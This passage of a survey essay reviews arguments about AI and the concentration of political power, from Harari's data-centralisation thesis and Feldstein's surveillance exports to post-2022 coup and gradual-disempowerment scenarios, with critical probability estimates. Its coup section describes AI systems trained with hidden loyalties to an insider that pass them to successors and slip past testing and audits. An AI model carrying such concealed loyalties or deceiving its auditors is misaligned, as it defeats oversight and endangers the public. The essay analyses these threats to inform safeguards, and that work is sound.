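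In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a Yale law journal, Manheim and Kaplan (2019) applied the idea to the United States. They wrote that humans may not be at risk as a species but their democratic institutions surely are. They cited Cambridge Analytica's profiling of Facebook users and concluded that Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai, the chief executives of Facebook and Google, seemed to have more control over Americans' lives and futures than elected representatives did.

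Manheim and Kaplan also cited big nudging as a "robust example" of manipulation, quoting the *Scientific American* article's description of it as a way to "govern the masses efficiently". The article says big nudging appears this way "to many", and argues in the next paragraphs that it will not work. The quotation therefore shows that the earlier warning had influence, but adds no evidence that the method succeeds.

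Their claim about the two executives is hard to test. Choosing what appears at the top of a screen can influence millions of people, but it is a different power from taxing or imprisoning them. Manheim and Kaplan also ended by proposing laws for Congress to pass, which makes sense only if elected representatives can still overrule the companies. Their complaint that Congress had hardly tried to do so is better supported. In 2017, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each spent roughly three times as much on AI research as the whole federal government.

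Naming Zuckerberg and Pichai together also hides a difference in how securely they held power. Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the votes at Facebook, so other shareholders could not remove him. Pichai was a manager whom Alphabet's board could dismiss, and the company's founders held most of the votes. If technology companies do rule, Facebook was a case of rule by an owner, while Google was closer to the rule by managers that Burnham had predicted, as long as the founders agreed with Pichai.

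### Central data and dictatorship

The historian Yuval Noah Harari was more concerned with which kind of government AI would favour than with who runs a platform. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay in *The Atlantic*, Harari (2018) treated democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information.

1. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, whereas dictatorships bring both together in one place.
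2. In the twentieth century nobody could process so much information in one place quickly enough. This is one reason why the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States.
3. AI can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and machine learning works better with more data.
4. A government that ignores privacy and pools everything about a billion people will therefore have better algorithms than a society with partial records on a million.
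5. The dictators' main handicap may become their decisive advantage.

Harari expected people to lose economic value at the same time, and with it political power, a point Garfinkel later developed in more detail. Harari thought a "useless class" might emerge by 2050. He also thought AI would probably always obey its human masters rather than rule them, and that its obedience was the better reason to fear it, because it would give more power to those who already have it. This is nearly the reverse of Wiener's warning about the genie.

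Whether the fourth step holds depends on what the data are for. A random sample of a million people is enough to estimate the prevalence of a common illness to within about a tenth of a percentage point, so a billion records would rarely change a policy. Nor would a larger database help a dictator much in setting the price of bread. But for a disease that affects one person in a million, the sample would contain about one patient and a database of a billion people about a thousand. Harari's own example, genetic and medical research, is therefore one of the best for his case.

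Pooling data also does not require a dictator. An elected government can create a national health database by law, with courts and a parliament to control its use. Harari's argument supports centralizing data more strongly than it supports centralizing political power.

The nine scholars in *Scientific American* disagreed with him about the third step. They argued that society's complexity grows faster than the amount of data, which in turn grows faster than the ability to process it. A central system must therefore ignore much of the local knowledge that good decisions need, however fast its computers are. They expected local control to keep its advantage in city traffic, and even more so in whole economies.

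Neither side measured these rates of growth, but a simpler reason to doubt that dictatorships will catch up is that their officials are often afraid to report bad news. Faster computers do not correct false data, such as a false harvest figure. Satellites and sensors might reduce the problem by replacing some of their reports, so a dictatorship would gain most from AI where machines can observe things directly.

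Harari cited chess as a reason to think that human judgement would not be needed for long. In 2016 Danaher wrote that teams of people and computers played the best chess, though the strongest human players were often poor partners because they second-guessed the machine. By 2018, according to Harari, the human partners had lost their value. AlphaZero, a Google program, had taught itself the game in four hours and then played 100 games against a former computer champion without losing any.

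Democracy Digest's *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* quotes the remedy at the end of Harari's essay. He wanted people to prevent too much data from gathering in too few hands, and to keep distributed processing more efficient than central processing. Parliaments can legislate against the concentration of data, but keeping distributed processing more efficient depends largely on what engineers can invent.

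### Surveillance that governments can buy

Harari also gave an example of surveillance replacing staff, writing that cameras, drones and spy software let surprisingly few Israeli soldiers control about 2.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank. He described an error from October 2017, when a labourer posted "Good morning" in Arabic beside a picture of himself with a bulldozer. Facebook's translation software turned the greeting into "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him before discovering the mistake.

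In *How artificial intelligence systems could threaten democracy*, the political scientist Steven Feldstein (2019) reported that Chinese companies were exporting AI surveillance technology to at least 54 of the 90 countries he studied, which ranged from closed dictatorships to flawed democracies. Singapore had announced a programme to put 110,000 cameras on lamp posts, and Zimbabwe was creating a national image database that could be used for facial recognition.

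The worst case Feldstein described was Xinjiang, in western China, where the authorities combined facial recognition, compulsory DNA samples and monitoring of wireless networks, and fed the results into shared data systems. According to the US State Department, they had used these systems to help arbitrarily detain between one and two million people. Feldstein found no evidence that any other government had reached this level.

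Feldstein's figure of 54 countries counts sales, so it is a better measure of how many governments could acquire surveillance power than of how many had abused it. Huawei's cameras in a business district of the Philippines, for example, were meant to detect crime and help manage traffic, and a city may buy them for those reasons. But a later government could use the same cameras to follow its opponents.

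Xinjiang also had extensive police patrols. The machines helped the police choose whom to stop, but the rulers still needed loyal staff. Fully automated repression, which Dafoe and Garfinkel considered, would remove that need.

In Feldstein's account, the winners are mostly security services and the rulers who command them. Engineers appear as employees of suppliers, which include Microsoft, IBM and Cisco as well as Chinese companies. Suppliers might gain some power too, because a government that depends on Chinese systems to stay in control will find it harder to oppose China. In 2019 he thought China was mainly trying to dominate the market and make money.

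He warned that democracies were tempted too. American police were using software to predict where crimes would happen, even though analyses had found that biased records could make the results unfair. He also recalled how the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency had spied on civil rights protesters and political activists, as the public learned in the 1970s. They did this without machine learning, which suggests that the temptation is older than the technology and that machine learning mainly lets agencies watch more people.

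### Companies, coders and the law

A legislature can try to restrain private companies that hold the data and the tools. Paul Nemitz, a senior adviser at the European Commission, explained why this might be difficult. *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Nemitz, 2018) identified four sources of digital power. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's summary, these are money, which buys influence over politics and markets; control over the infrastructure of public discussion; the collection of personal data; and the companies' lead in developing AI.

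Nemitz insisted on considering the four advantages together. A steel company may have money for lobbyists, but it does not run the service on which voters read about the steel industry, keep a file on each voter's habits, or make software that its regulator needs. A company with all four can influence a law at every stage, from public debate to enforcement.

Nemitz distrusted the codes of ethics that many technology companies were writing at the time. He asked which problems society could safely leave to ethics and which needed enforceable, democratically approved rules. A company can change its own code whenever it likes, as OpenAI later did with its Charter. Nemitz wanted developers to build the principles of democracy, the rule of law and human rights into AI from the start. Simoncini (2026) makes a similar case for protection at the design stage in *The Constitutional Dimension of AI*.

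The problem Nemitz describes could also weaken the legislation he recommends, since companies that can influence politics can also influence the laws meant to restrain them. They do not always succeed, as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018 despite heavy lobbying. Nemitz worked for the institution that had proposed the regulation, so he had relevant experience and a professional reason to prefer legislation.

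Nearly all these writers expected rulers or companies to gain power, but the political scientist Akın Ünver (2018) described a scenario in which programmers gain it too. In *Artificial Intelligence, Authoritarianism and the Future of Political Systems*, he wrote of "coder oligarchies", in which guilds of programmers would ally with corporations and control the algorithms that states and businesses depend on. But in the same discussion he described companies as controlling the communities of programmers, which would make the companies the real rulers. He called such predictions alarmist and expected AI, like electricity, to favour no particular form of government.

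Hin-Yan Liu, a legal scholar in Copenhagen, tried to cover both immediate and extreme dangers in a single theory. *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, 2018) distinguished three levels of power. At the lowest, AI displaces everyday decisions about individuals and groups. At the next, it influences the direction a whole society takes. The highest involves threats to humanity's existence. Liu added that AI also weakens the means of checking power, partly by making people feel inferior to machines, and suggested that rules aimed narrowly at AI might miss this.

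Manheim and Kaplan had treated democracy and survival as separate concerns, but Liu's approach shows how they are connected. A company that can ignore a regulator over privacy can probably also ignore one over a dangerous experiment, so a stronger regulator would help with both. The approach is less helpful when nobody is exercising power. If an AI system causes a catastrophe that its owners did not want and cannot stop, courts and elections can punish the owners afterwards, but preventing the catastrophe is largely an engineering problem, which is easy to miss if both cases are called problems of power.

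### A limited defence of technocracy

The Norwegian political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra thought critics had condemned technocracy before examining it. He built a case on three premises in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020).

1. A society should judge policies by its own fundamental values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics.
2. It should adopt the policies that do best by that standard.
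3. AI is better than people at finding and carrying out the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering, and complex social and economic questions.

These seem to imply that AI should make and carry out policy in such areas, while people keep control over society's goals. Sætra did not believe AI was good enough in 2020, and he told readers to treat the paper as void until it was.

To separate the political question from the technical one, Sætra imagined a society that finds a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. The box accepts goals and limits and returns policies. In rigorous tests it does much better than human experts, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it arrives at its policies. Sætra asked whether the society should use it.

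Sætra considered five objections. The first two were that people may need politics to flourish and that they may refuse to accept a government in which they take no part. He replied that most people play little part in making policy today, and that a politics limited to basic values might be easier to join. The third was that machines cannot be moral and should not affect people's wellbeing. He replied that such a rule would ban even automatic braking in cars. The fourth concerned transparency, and he argued that ministers already rely on economists whose reasoning they cannot follow. The fifth concerned accountability, and he proposed that a human council or the system's makers should answer for its decisions.

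In 2016, Danaher had accepted that people already defer to experts, but he saw no reason to cherish this and warned that data-mining might widen the gap between experts and everyone else. There is also a practical difference, because a minister who cannot follow one economist can ask another, who may disagree and explain why, while a society that relies on a single system cannot get a second opinion. Independently built systems that check one another would help, provided they did not all learn from the same data.

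Sætra's division between goals and policies is the weakest part of his case. Citizens might vote for both prosperity and equality, but one tax plan would raise average income by 3% and widen the gap between rich and poor, while another would raise it by 1% and narrow the gap. The vote does not settle which plan is better, because nobody has said how much income is worth how much equality. A government makes thousands of such choices, and whoever sets the system's weights makes them. Sætra wrote that technical issues are also political, but he still left them to the machine.

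He also conceded that real AI differs from the box because somebody makes it. He wrote that putting AI in power in a certain sense puts its creators in power, and that many of them want to maximise profit. He therefore required close supervision, a backup in case the system fails, and the ability to reduce its role. Those conditions restore much of what critics had demanded. They also show how much the argument for the box relied on its having no known maker, since nobody could suspect it of serving an owner.

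Sætra cited WeBuildAI, a project that involved people in designing an algorithm for transporting donated food, as evidence that citizens could take part. It made the service more efficient, and people thought the results were fairer. The example is encouraging, but it is small, and those involved broadly agreed on what the service was for.

His defence works best for tasks like that one, or for traffic lights, where people share a goal and notice bad results within a day. Danaher's objection is strongest where the state uses force against individuals, or where a mistake takes decades to appear, as in a pension system that may look successful for thirty years before anyone discovers that the program was wrong.

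Sætra did not go on to campaign for rule by machines. A later University of Oslo profile describes him as arguing that democracy might need new and stronger defences if human involvement in politics matters. In *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, he found some hope in using AI to support democracy but also serious dangers.

### What experts expected by 2030

In the summer of 2019 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology developers, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists whether the use of technology would weaken or strengthen democracy by 2030. Elon University's *The Future of Democracy in the Digital Age* (2020) gives the answers of 979 people.

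| Expected effect on core aspects of democracy by 2030 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly weaken | 49% |
| Mostly strengthen | 33% |
| Not much change | 18% |

Many of the pessimists thought people in power would build systems to serve themselves. Neal Gorenflo, an editor, blamed a few big corporations and feared a collapse in people's ability to govern themselves, perhaps well before 2030. Anita Salem, a researcher at the Naval Postgraduate School, predicted that companies would control both top officials and most voters. Like most of the academic warnings, these answers focused more on owners and politicians than on engineers.

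The percentages describe only the 979 people who answered. The organisers did not sample at random, and there is no complete list of technology experts to sample from. If they had drawn 979 names at random from such a list and everyone had replied, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, and the gap between pessimists and optimists would be convincing. People with strong views may also have been more likely to reply, especially so soon after the Cambridge Analytica affair. Expertise in software also does not guarantee good judgement about elections.

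The question was about technology in general, so the answers are not forecasts about AI. It mentioned use by citizens, civil society groups and governments but left out companies, which many respondents blamed. It also did not define how much change would count as weakening. Judith Donath, a fellow at Harvard, declined to choose an answer and described two very different futures instead.

Most warnings from these years have no deadline, but the following predictions are specific enough to check, at least partly. The deadlines in the *Scientific American* article run from 2015, when the German version appeared, though readers of the English version might count from 2017.

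- **Sensors and data, 2025:** Helbing and his co-authors cited an estimate of 150 billion networked sensors, about 20 for each person, after which the amount of data would double every 12 hours. The number of sensors can be checked. The doubling could not last, since in 133 days it would multiply the data by a number with 80 zeros, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.
- **Companies, 2025:** They predicted that 40% of the top 500 companies would vanish within a decade. They did not specify a list or say whether a company that merges with another has vanished.
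- **Jobs, 2025 to 2035:** They expected algorithms to threaten about half of all jobs. This is harder to check, because a threatened job may still exist.
- **Machine ability, 2020 to 2060:** They expected supercomputers to surpass people in almost all areas at some point in these forty years.
- **China's "Citizen Score", no date:** They wrote that every Chinese citizen would receive a score affecting loans, jobs and travel visas. Elsewhere in the same article they described the scheme as already under way.
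- **Human ability, a few decades from 2018:** Harari thought that human intelligence would probably remain far ahead of computers in numerous fields for at least this long. This can fail much sooner than his suggestion that a useless class might exist by 2050.
- **Disruption from new media, 2024 to 2026:** Paul Saffo, a forecaster who answered the Pew and Elon questions, expected five to seven difficult years and then an improvement.
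- **Democracy, 2030:** The 49% and the 33% cannot both be right, but someone will first have to decide which aspects of democracy to measure.

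## Arguments since 2022 that AI could let a small group take or keep power

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more researchers began to ask what would happen if people in power no longer needed anyone else. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) sorted the large-scale risks in 86 academic papers into 13 categories, one of which was the concentration of military, economic or political power in the hands of whoever controls AI.

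### Orders that people can refuse

The later arguments share the premise that rulers depend on other people's cooperation. A ruler who wants to jail opponents needs police officers to make the arrests, clerks to keep the files and taxpayers to pay for both. Any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. If AI systems that follow the ruler's orders can do the same work, the ruler no longer needs these people.

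*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives several examples of people checking power by refusing orders. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did the deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals showed the public that something was badly wrong, and Nixon left office ten months later.

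*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the premise to the whole population. It argues that states' need for citizens' labour, taxes and military service helps explain why they built public schools and extended political rights. Garfinkel had made a similar argument about elites and workers in 2021. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can give its citizens less attention.

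Refusal is a less dependable check than these examples suggest. Staff at the Dutch tax authority penalised innocent parents for years, and soldiers have staged coups as well as prevented them. Officials can also disobey good orders, such as an order to stop taking bribes. AI could remove both justified and harmful disobedience, so whether the change was an improvement or a disaster would depend on the ruler.

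### A ministry that replaces its staff

In a hypothetical ministry that pays housing benefit, the minister wants to stop payments in districts that vote for the opposition. The order is illegal, so it works only if nobody who has to carry it out refuses and tells a journalist. If the order needs *n* people, and each has a 1% chance of doing so whatever the others do, the chance that nobody does is 0.99 to the power *n*. The ministry automates in four stages, and all the numbers are invented.

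| Stage | What people still do | People the order needs | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts the letters | Caseworkers decide every claim | 2,000 | About 2 in a billion |
| AI decides routine claims | Staff handle hard cases and appeals | 300 | 5% |
| AI also decides appeals | Supervisors check a sample | 40 | 67% |
| AI also checks the sample | The minister's office gives instructions | 5 | 95% |

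In a real ministry, people's choices would not be independent. One refusal might encourage fifty more, or fear might keep everyone quiet. The example still shows why it would be hard to say when the danger began. Every stage saves money, and claimants probably get their payments sooner. Nobody has broken a law by the time the ministry automates appeals, which is the stage that removes the most protection.

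Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to make such changes for ordinary reasons. States compete with one another, software works around the clock, and an AI system that its owners can control does not take bribes or build its own following.

By the fourth stage, the main check on the minister is what the system will refuse to do. A system that reliably follows the law could be a better check than 2,000 frightened caseworkers. But the minister might lie to it, for instance by claiming that inspectors had found mass fraud in those districts. Davidson and colleagues think AI systems will by default have much less context than people and be easier to fool.

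Someone also has to decide what the system refuses to do. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, points out that a government that buys AI from a leading developer also buys the developer's built-in constraints. Some authority then passes from elected officials to the company. In the ministry, the caseworkers' power to refuse would have moved to an unelected supplier.

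### A regime that outlives its ruler

The ministry's voters could still remove the minister at the next election. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, worry about a regime that nobody could remove, and their argument starts with terrorism:

1. AI could help small groups to kill very large numbers of people, for example with engineered diseases.
2. Governments might respond with intense surveillance and keep powerful AI in the hands of a trusted minority.
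3. That minority could use AI to watch the population, spread propaganda and direct autonomous weapons. It would not need millions of willing functionaries.
4. AI would give the regime continuity. Past regimes were vulnerable when a dictator died, but an AI system is hard to "kill".
5. The result could be lock-in, a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to reverse.

Continuity is the weakest point. When the dictator dies, somebody has to inherit the authority to command the system, and a son and two generals may all claim it. The system could avoid this dispute by continuing to follow the dead ruler's instructions, but then it would be governing, and the heirs would have a strong reason to switch it off.

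Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, discussed how long such a regime could last when Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed her in December 2025. Like Caplan, she attributed the fall of the Soviet Union partly to its rivals, and she thought a regime without rivals might last much longer. She also raised a possibility that Caplan had not considered, that several powers might divide the world's resources among themselves and have AI systems enforce the deal forever, though she was not sure the technology would allow it.

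Either version requires much more than a successful coup. Davidson and colleagues accept that if the plotters controlled only one country, other countries could prevent lock-in, unless treaties of non-interference also became permanent.

Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that lock-in would preserve a society's moral mistakes. They give the hypothetical example of powerful AI trained in the 1960s, when many people would have seen no problem with moral defects that are obvious today.

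### Safety rules that leave fewer people in control

To keep AI from terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend restricting access to the most dangerous systems, which is a mild form of the second step in their own warning. They acknowledge this and ask for a balance. Yoshua Bengio had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a temporary halt to the development of more powerful AI. That September Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, tried to find a way out of the dilemma. His reasoning runs as follows:

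1. AI with superhuman abilities could emerge within a few years, and only a few companies develop the most advanced systems.
2. Whoever controls such AI could use it for surveillance, policing, weapons and influence over elections, and would hold more power than anyone in history.
3. If governments license developers and restrict the open release of powerful models, even fewer people will control the technology.
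4. Democracies should therefore spread the most sensitive research across laboratories in many countries, so that no single company or government can dominate.

These laboratories would be independent non-profits, funded mostly by governments. They would build AI to defend against "rogue" AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. They would share their progress with one another but keep it from the public, and their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance.

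This network is the most doubtful part of the argument, because its members would together hold the strongest AI in the world and work largely in secret. Suppose each laboratory has a 5% chance of falling into the hands of people who misuse it. With five independent laboratories, the chance that at least one does is 23%, while the chance that all five do is about one in three million. The network is therefore safer than a single laboratory only if four honest laboratories can contain a dishonest one.

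The case for spreading power over AI depends on how well defence keeps up with attack. Bengio expects a rogue system to face several good ones of at least equal ability. Hendrycks and colleagues think the attacker has the advantage with engineered diseases, because one release can spread around the world before anyone mounts a defence. If they are right, every additional laboratory is another possible source of a leak. The case for spreading power is stronger where attacks are slow or easy to block.

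Bengio also had a reason to fear concentrated power under a well-meaning ruler. He compared dictators to machine-learning systems that settle on one interpretation of the data, and democracies to systems that weigh every plausible interpretation. Harari had argued that AI would help dictators process information, but more information is little help to a ruler who has stopped considering other explanations. Bengio's comparison is too generous to democracies, which have sometimes been as certain and as wrong as dictators.

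Bengio's *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (December 2025) lists concentration of power among strong actors as one of three new kinds of catastrophe, along with chaos caused by weak actors and loss of control to AI. In a Journal of Democracy essay, Danielle Allen and E. Glen Weyl describe a similar pair of opposite dangers, that democracies could lose control over key functions of the state or that a few people could gain too much control over them.

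### Three routes to a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are more specific about how someone might seize power. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. In April 2025, they described such AI as far beyond the systems of the time.

They estimated how large an AI workforce could be by dividing a company's compute by a human brain's. In 2030 the largest AI company might have compute for 10²³ operations per second, and estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Assuming AI uses compute as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a human-level worker. Even the low figure is about the size of a large country's army.

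One route begins with AI that is openly loyal to a single leader.

1. Rival countries are automating their armed forces, so a government hurries to buy robots that replace soldiers.
2. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow the commander's orders.
3. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.
4. The head of state gives an illegal order, and enough of the robots obey.

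The third step is the most likely to be noticed. Officers, lawyers, legislators and engineers would examine such a system before the army used it, and could still refuse to approve it. With automation, people would have to refuse while the system was being designed instead of during the coup. They would have more time to object but feel less urgency.

With hidden loyalties, nobody has to approve anything.

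1. A person inside an AI project, most plausibly a senior executive, makes a system that appears to serve its users but secretly serves that person.
2. AI systems now do most of the research, so this system passes the loyalty on to its successors.
3. Governments and armies test the successors, find nothing wrong and deploy them.
4. The systems act together when their real master tells them to.

This scenario depends on tests failing to detect the AI's hidden loyalty. In 2025 researchers could already train AI to deceive its users, but Davidson and colleagues called this deception basic and easy to discover. They thought broad testing, or examining a model's internal workings and training data, might still detect deception in later systems. An auditor with enough access and equally good AI might therefore catch the loyalty, but one who sees only the finished product probably would not.

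Exclusive access is the third route, and it can work even if no army uses AI.

1. Rising costs, faster progress or a government takeover leave one AI project far ahead of the rest.
2. Inside that project, security rules and automation restrict the best systems to a few leaders.
3. The leaders use the systems' advice, persuasion and hacking skills to gain power faster than others can respond.

The lead has to be large and long-lasting. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research, improved software alone would bring about three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A four-month lead would then be enormous, but without that burst rivals would have time to catch up. The third step is also vague about how superior intelligence turns into control of territory, although, according to the report, a few battalions have been enough for past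 coups when other forces did not intervene.

In these arguments, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and rarely ordinary engineers. In one hypothetical scenario, the head of a government AI project replaces its human researchers with AI that answers only to him. He later makes the army's new systems secretly loyal to him, and nobody is left on the staff to notice.

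Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, let independent teams check it for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with auditors, legislators of several parties and civil society. They also recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough AI to stage a coup.

Rules of this kind need an interpreter, and the report describes a danger with each option. If systems follow the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, those people gain power that isn't visible in the text. A committee with the final word could stage a coup itself. A system that follows only the text may act on a loophole. Courts are less dangerous at present because people obey them only within reason, and an army would probably ignore judges who declared themselves the government. The report mainly recommends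 testing the rules beforehand against a huge number of strange cases.

Safeguards can also shift power from one group that might abuse it to another. Hadshar told Qureshi that checks for hidden loyalties would make a coup by a company harder, but would also stop a well-meaning company from secretly preparing to disable its systems if a government misused them. Government oversight of AI companies has a similar drawback if the government itself is planning to seize power.

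### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without a coup or anyone seeking to rule. In what they call gradual disempowerment, human influence would shrink step by step as AI replaced the people institutions depend on for work and consent.

1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well at present. People vote and choose what to buy, but these systems also cannot run without human work.
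2. Companies and states that replace people with AI outcompete those that do not, so the replacement spreads.
3. People lose their wages and with them their influence as consumers. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to please citizens.
4. Attempts to repair one institution put more weight on another that is also weakening.
5. People end up unable to influence important outcomes, and in the worst case unable to afford food or energy.

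The fourth and most original step considers a government that taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This would solve the immediate problem of lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the state would now depend on it, so they would have less bargaining power even if they had more money.

The argument is most likely to fail at the third step, where governments stop needing citizens' work and so stop serving them. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway lives partly on oil and is still a democracy, though it was already one when it found the oil. Neither example is decisive, since pensioners have working relatives and Norway still taxes wages. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen a society without this dependence on human work, which makes the claim hard to support or refute.

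Nobody has to gain power in this account. Owners may keep their wealth for a time, but the paper cites the researcher Beren Millidge's comparison of them to the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. It also quotes one of the few dated forecasts in this literature. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with most of the risk falling between 2030 and 2040.

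Hadshar's own account combines this slide with deliberate ambition. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* the danger comes from power grabs, from wealth, and from damage to people's ability to understand what is happening, each of which makes the others worse. She does not expect Americans to lose the vote. As she described it to Qureshi, elections could cease to matter in the following way:

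1. Organisations with the best AI become as effective as if they had hired ten or a hundred times as many people.
2. Most people lose their jobs and depend on payments from the state.
3. Political parties automate the choice of candidates with biased systems from large technology companies, and the candidates who emerge approve of what the companies are doing.
4. The candidates compete over who will pay voters most, and the voters are content because they are getting richer.
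5. A small group decides foreign policy, investment and what information people see.

The least convincing step in the scenario is the narrowing of the candidates. An outsider can enter a party primary or found a new party, and a rival company or an angry billionaire might pay for the campaign. Narrowing the field works only if almost nobody hears of the outsider, or if voters do not care who decides foreign policy as long as the payments arrive. If voters elect a government that the leading AI companies oppose, and it then taxes them or breaks them up, that would show that elections still matter.

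In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho doubts that the payments would continue. He describes a scenario he considers unlikely but catastrophic, in which elites no longer need workers and so have no reason to support a basic income. Human productivity also collapses because people stop learning skills that machines already have. Voters would be powerless, as in Hadshar's scenario, but poor rather than comfortable. This difference matters for prevention because poor people are more likely to notice that something has gone wrong.

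### Competing developers, strong states and invented stories

All these arguments require power over AI to end up in few hands, and several trends suggest it may not. Davidson and colleagues note that the number of groups training the most expensive models rose from four before 2020 to more than twenty afterwards, and that newcomers can match older systems cheaply. They reply that newcomers arrive a year or two late, which could be far too late if AI is speeding up its own development. Even with several equal companies, an executive or official could misuse one of them. Competition is a good defence against a coup by one company if progress stays smooth, but it does little to prevent gradual disempowerment because it drives companies to replace their staff with AI.

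Governments can also tax AI companies, break them up or send police to their data centres. This is a strong argument against a company defeating a state, but a weaker one against the two joining forces. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government puts all AI development under a council of nine. The leading company gets three of the seats and also supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president wants to block the company's merger, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails without the company having to defy the government.

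Carvalho expects AI companies to become partners of the security services and to gain the ability to launch the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country or a firm access to their systems. Like the engineers' strike that Veblen imagined, this would let a company stop a system but not govern with it. A company that carried out the threat would also give every government a reason to build its own AI.

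The evidence is weaker than the detailed stories suggest. In the scenario with the council, the American economy triples by 2035, which means growth of about 20% a year if it starts in 2029. Vivid details also make a story seem more likely than it is. If a route to a coup has four steps, and each has a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole route has only a 24% chance. But if there are three such routes and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56%. The real routes are not independent, since all of them need very capable AI, and nobody has measured the chance of each step.

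Some of the evidence is stronger than fiction, including experiments in which researchers trained AI to hide its goals, the history of coups, and studies of states that depend on oil revenue. But none of it covers a society in which machines do most of the work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as their common assumption. Bengio argued in 2023 that when the stakes are this high, the lack of clear evidence against a danger is reason enough for caution and research. His argument is a good case for research and for precautions with few drawbacks, but it gives little help in choosing among precautions with serious drawbacks, especially since some of them also concentrate power.

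One objection is that almost everyone would lose if a handful of people took control, including most people who are powerful now, so they all have a reason to prevent it. Hadshar takes this seriously, but she fears that people will not see what is happening in time, because changes will come too fast to follow without AI and the AI may belong to the likely winners. She conceded to Qureshi that if AI became an obviously bad source of information, people might stop using it and escape the worst outcomes. AI might even help a majority organise faster than ever before.

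### Whom the later authors cite

Much of this resembles the older warnings, but the reference lists include few of the earlier writers. Kulveit and colleagues do not cite Wiener, Weizenbaum, Caplan or any of the Irvine studies. Their list includes Harari only as a co-author of a 2023 paper on managing AI risks, whose first author was Bengio. Davidson and colleagues do not cite Harari, Caplan or the Irvine studies. Neither list includes Garfinkel's essay on democracy, the closest earlier match for the premise about cooperation.

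Both works cite Bostrom, mainly for what machines might do. Davidson and colleagues cite *Superintelligence* for the danger that AI systems themselves seize power. Kulveit and colleagues cite his 2002 paper on existential risks for a scenario in which evolution slowly erodes human values, and *Superintelligence* for a future economy that grows without any conscious beings to enjoy it. Bostrom also suggested that a small group might impose its own goals through the first superintelligence. That idea is nearer to the subject of *AI-Enabled Coups*, but the paper does not cite *Superintelligence* for it.

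The passage on concentrated power by Hendrycks and colleagues has only two references, one for a remark about racist and sexist AI and the other for a remark about unnoticed moral catastrophes. Its claims about surveillance, totalitarian regimes and corporate power have no references. Bengio likewise credits no one for the sentence about a few individuals controlling superhuman AI. Hadshar did not name Caplan when she explained to Qureshi why the Soviet Union fell. She may still know his argument, because 80,000 Hours, which published her article, had recommended a podcast with him in its guide to stable totalitarianism.

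The later authors rely more on political science. Davidson and colleagues use research on how coups succeed and how dictators keep their supporters, while Kulveit and colleagues use Charles Tilly's history of European states and the theory of rentier states. A few earlier warnings about AI also have a traceable influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Feldstein's later book on digital repression, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite Dafoe's research agenda for the ways AI can redistribute power.

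Wiener's ideas may have reached these authors indirectly. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues base their model of government on 1960s work by David Easton and Karl Deutsch, and Deutsch had applied Wiener's cybernetics to politics. Both 2025 works also cite Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which quotes Wiener's 1960 warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine. This is his warning about the genie, not the one about people who use machines to control everyone else.

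Differences in vocabulary probably explain part of the gap. Uuk and colleagues searched for papers that contained "artificial intelligence" or a similar term together with a phrase such as "systemic risk". Michael wrote about "cybernation" and the Irvine group about "computing", so such a search would miss both. The Irvine studies would have been useful to the later authors because they are among the few attempts to measure who gained power when governments installed computers.

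### What changed after 2022

The missing citations do not make the later arguments copies. Most of them add something to an older idea.

| Older idea | Earlier source | What later authors add |
|---|---|---|
| Elites may stop needing workers and soldiers | Garfinkel, Dafoe | Officials and AI researchers also lose the chance to refuse |
| A regime without rivals could last | Caplan | AI might enforce a permanent deal between rivals |
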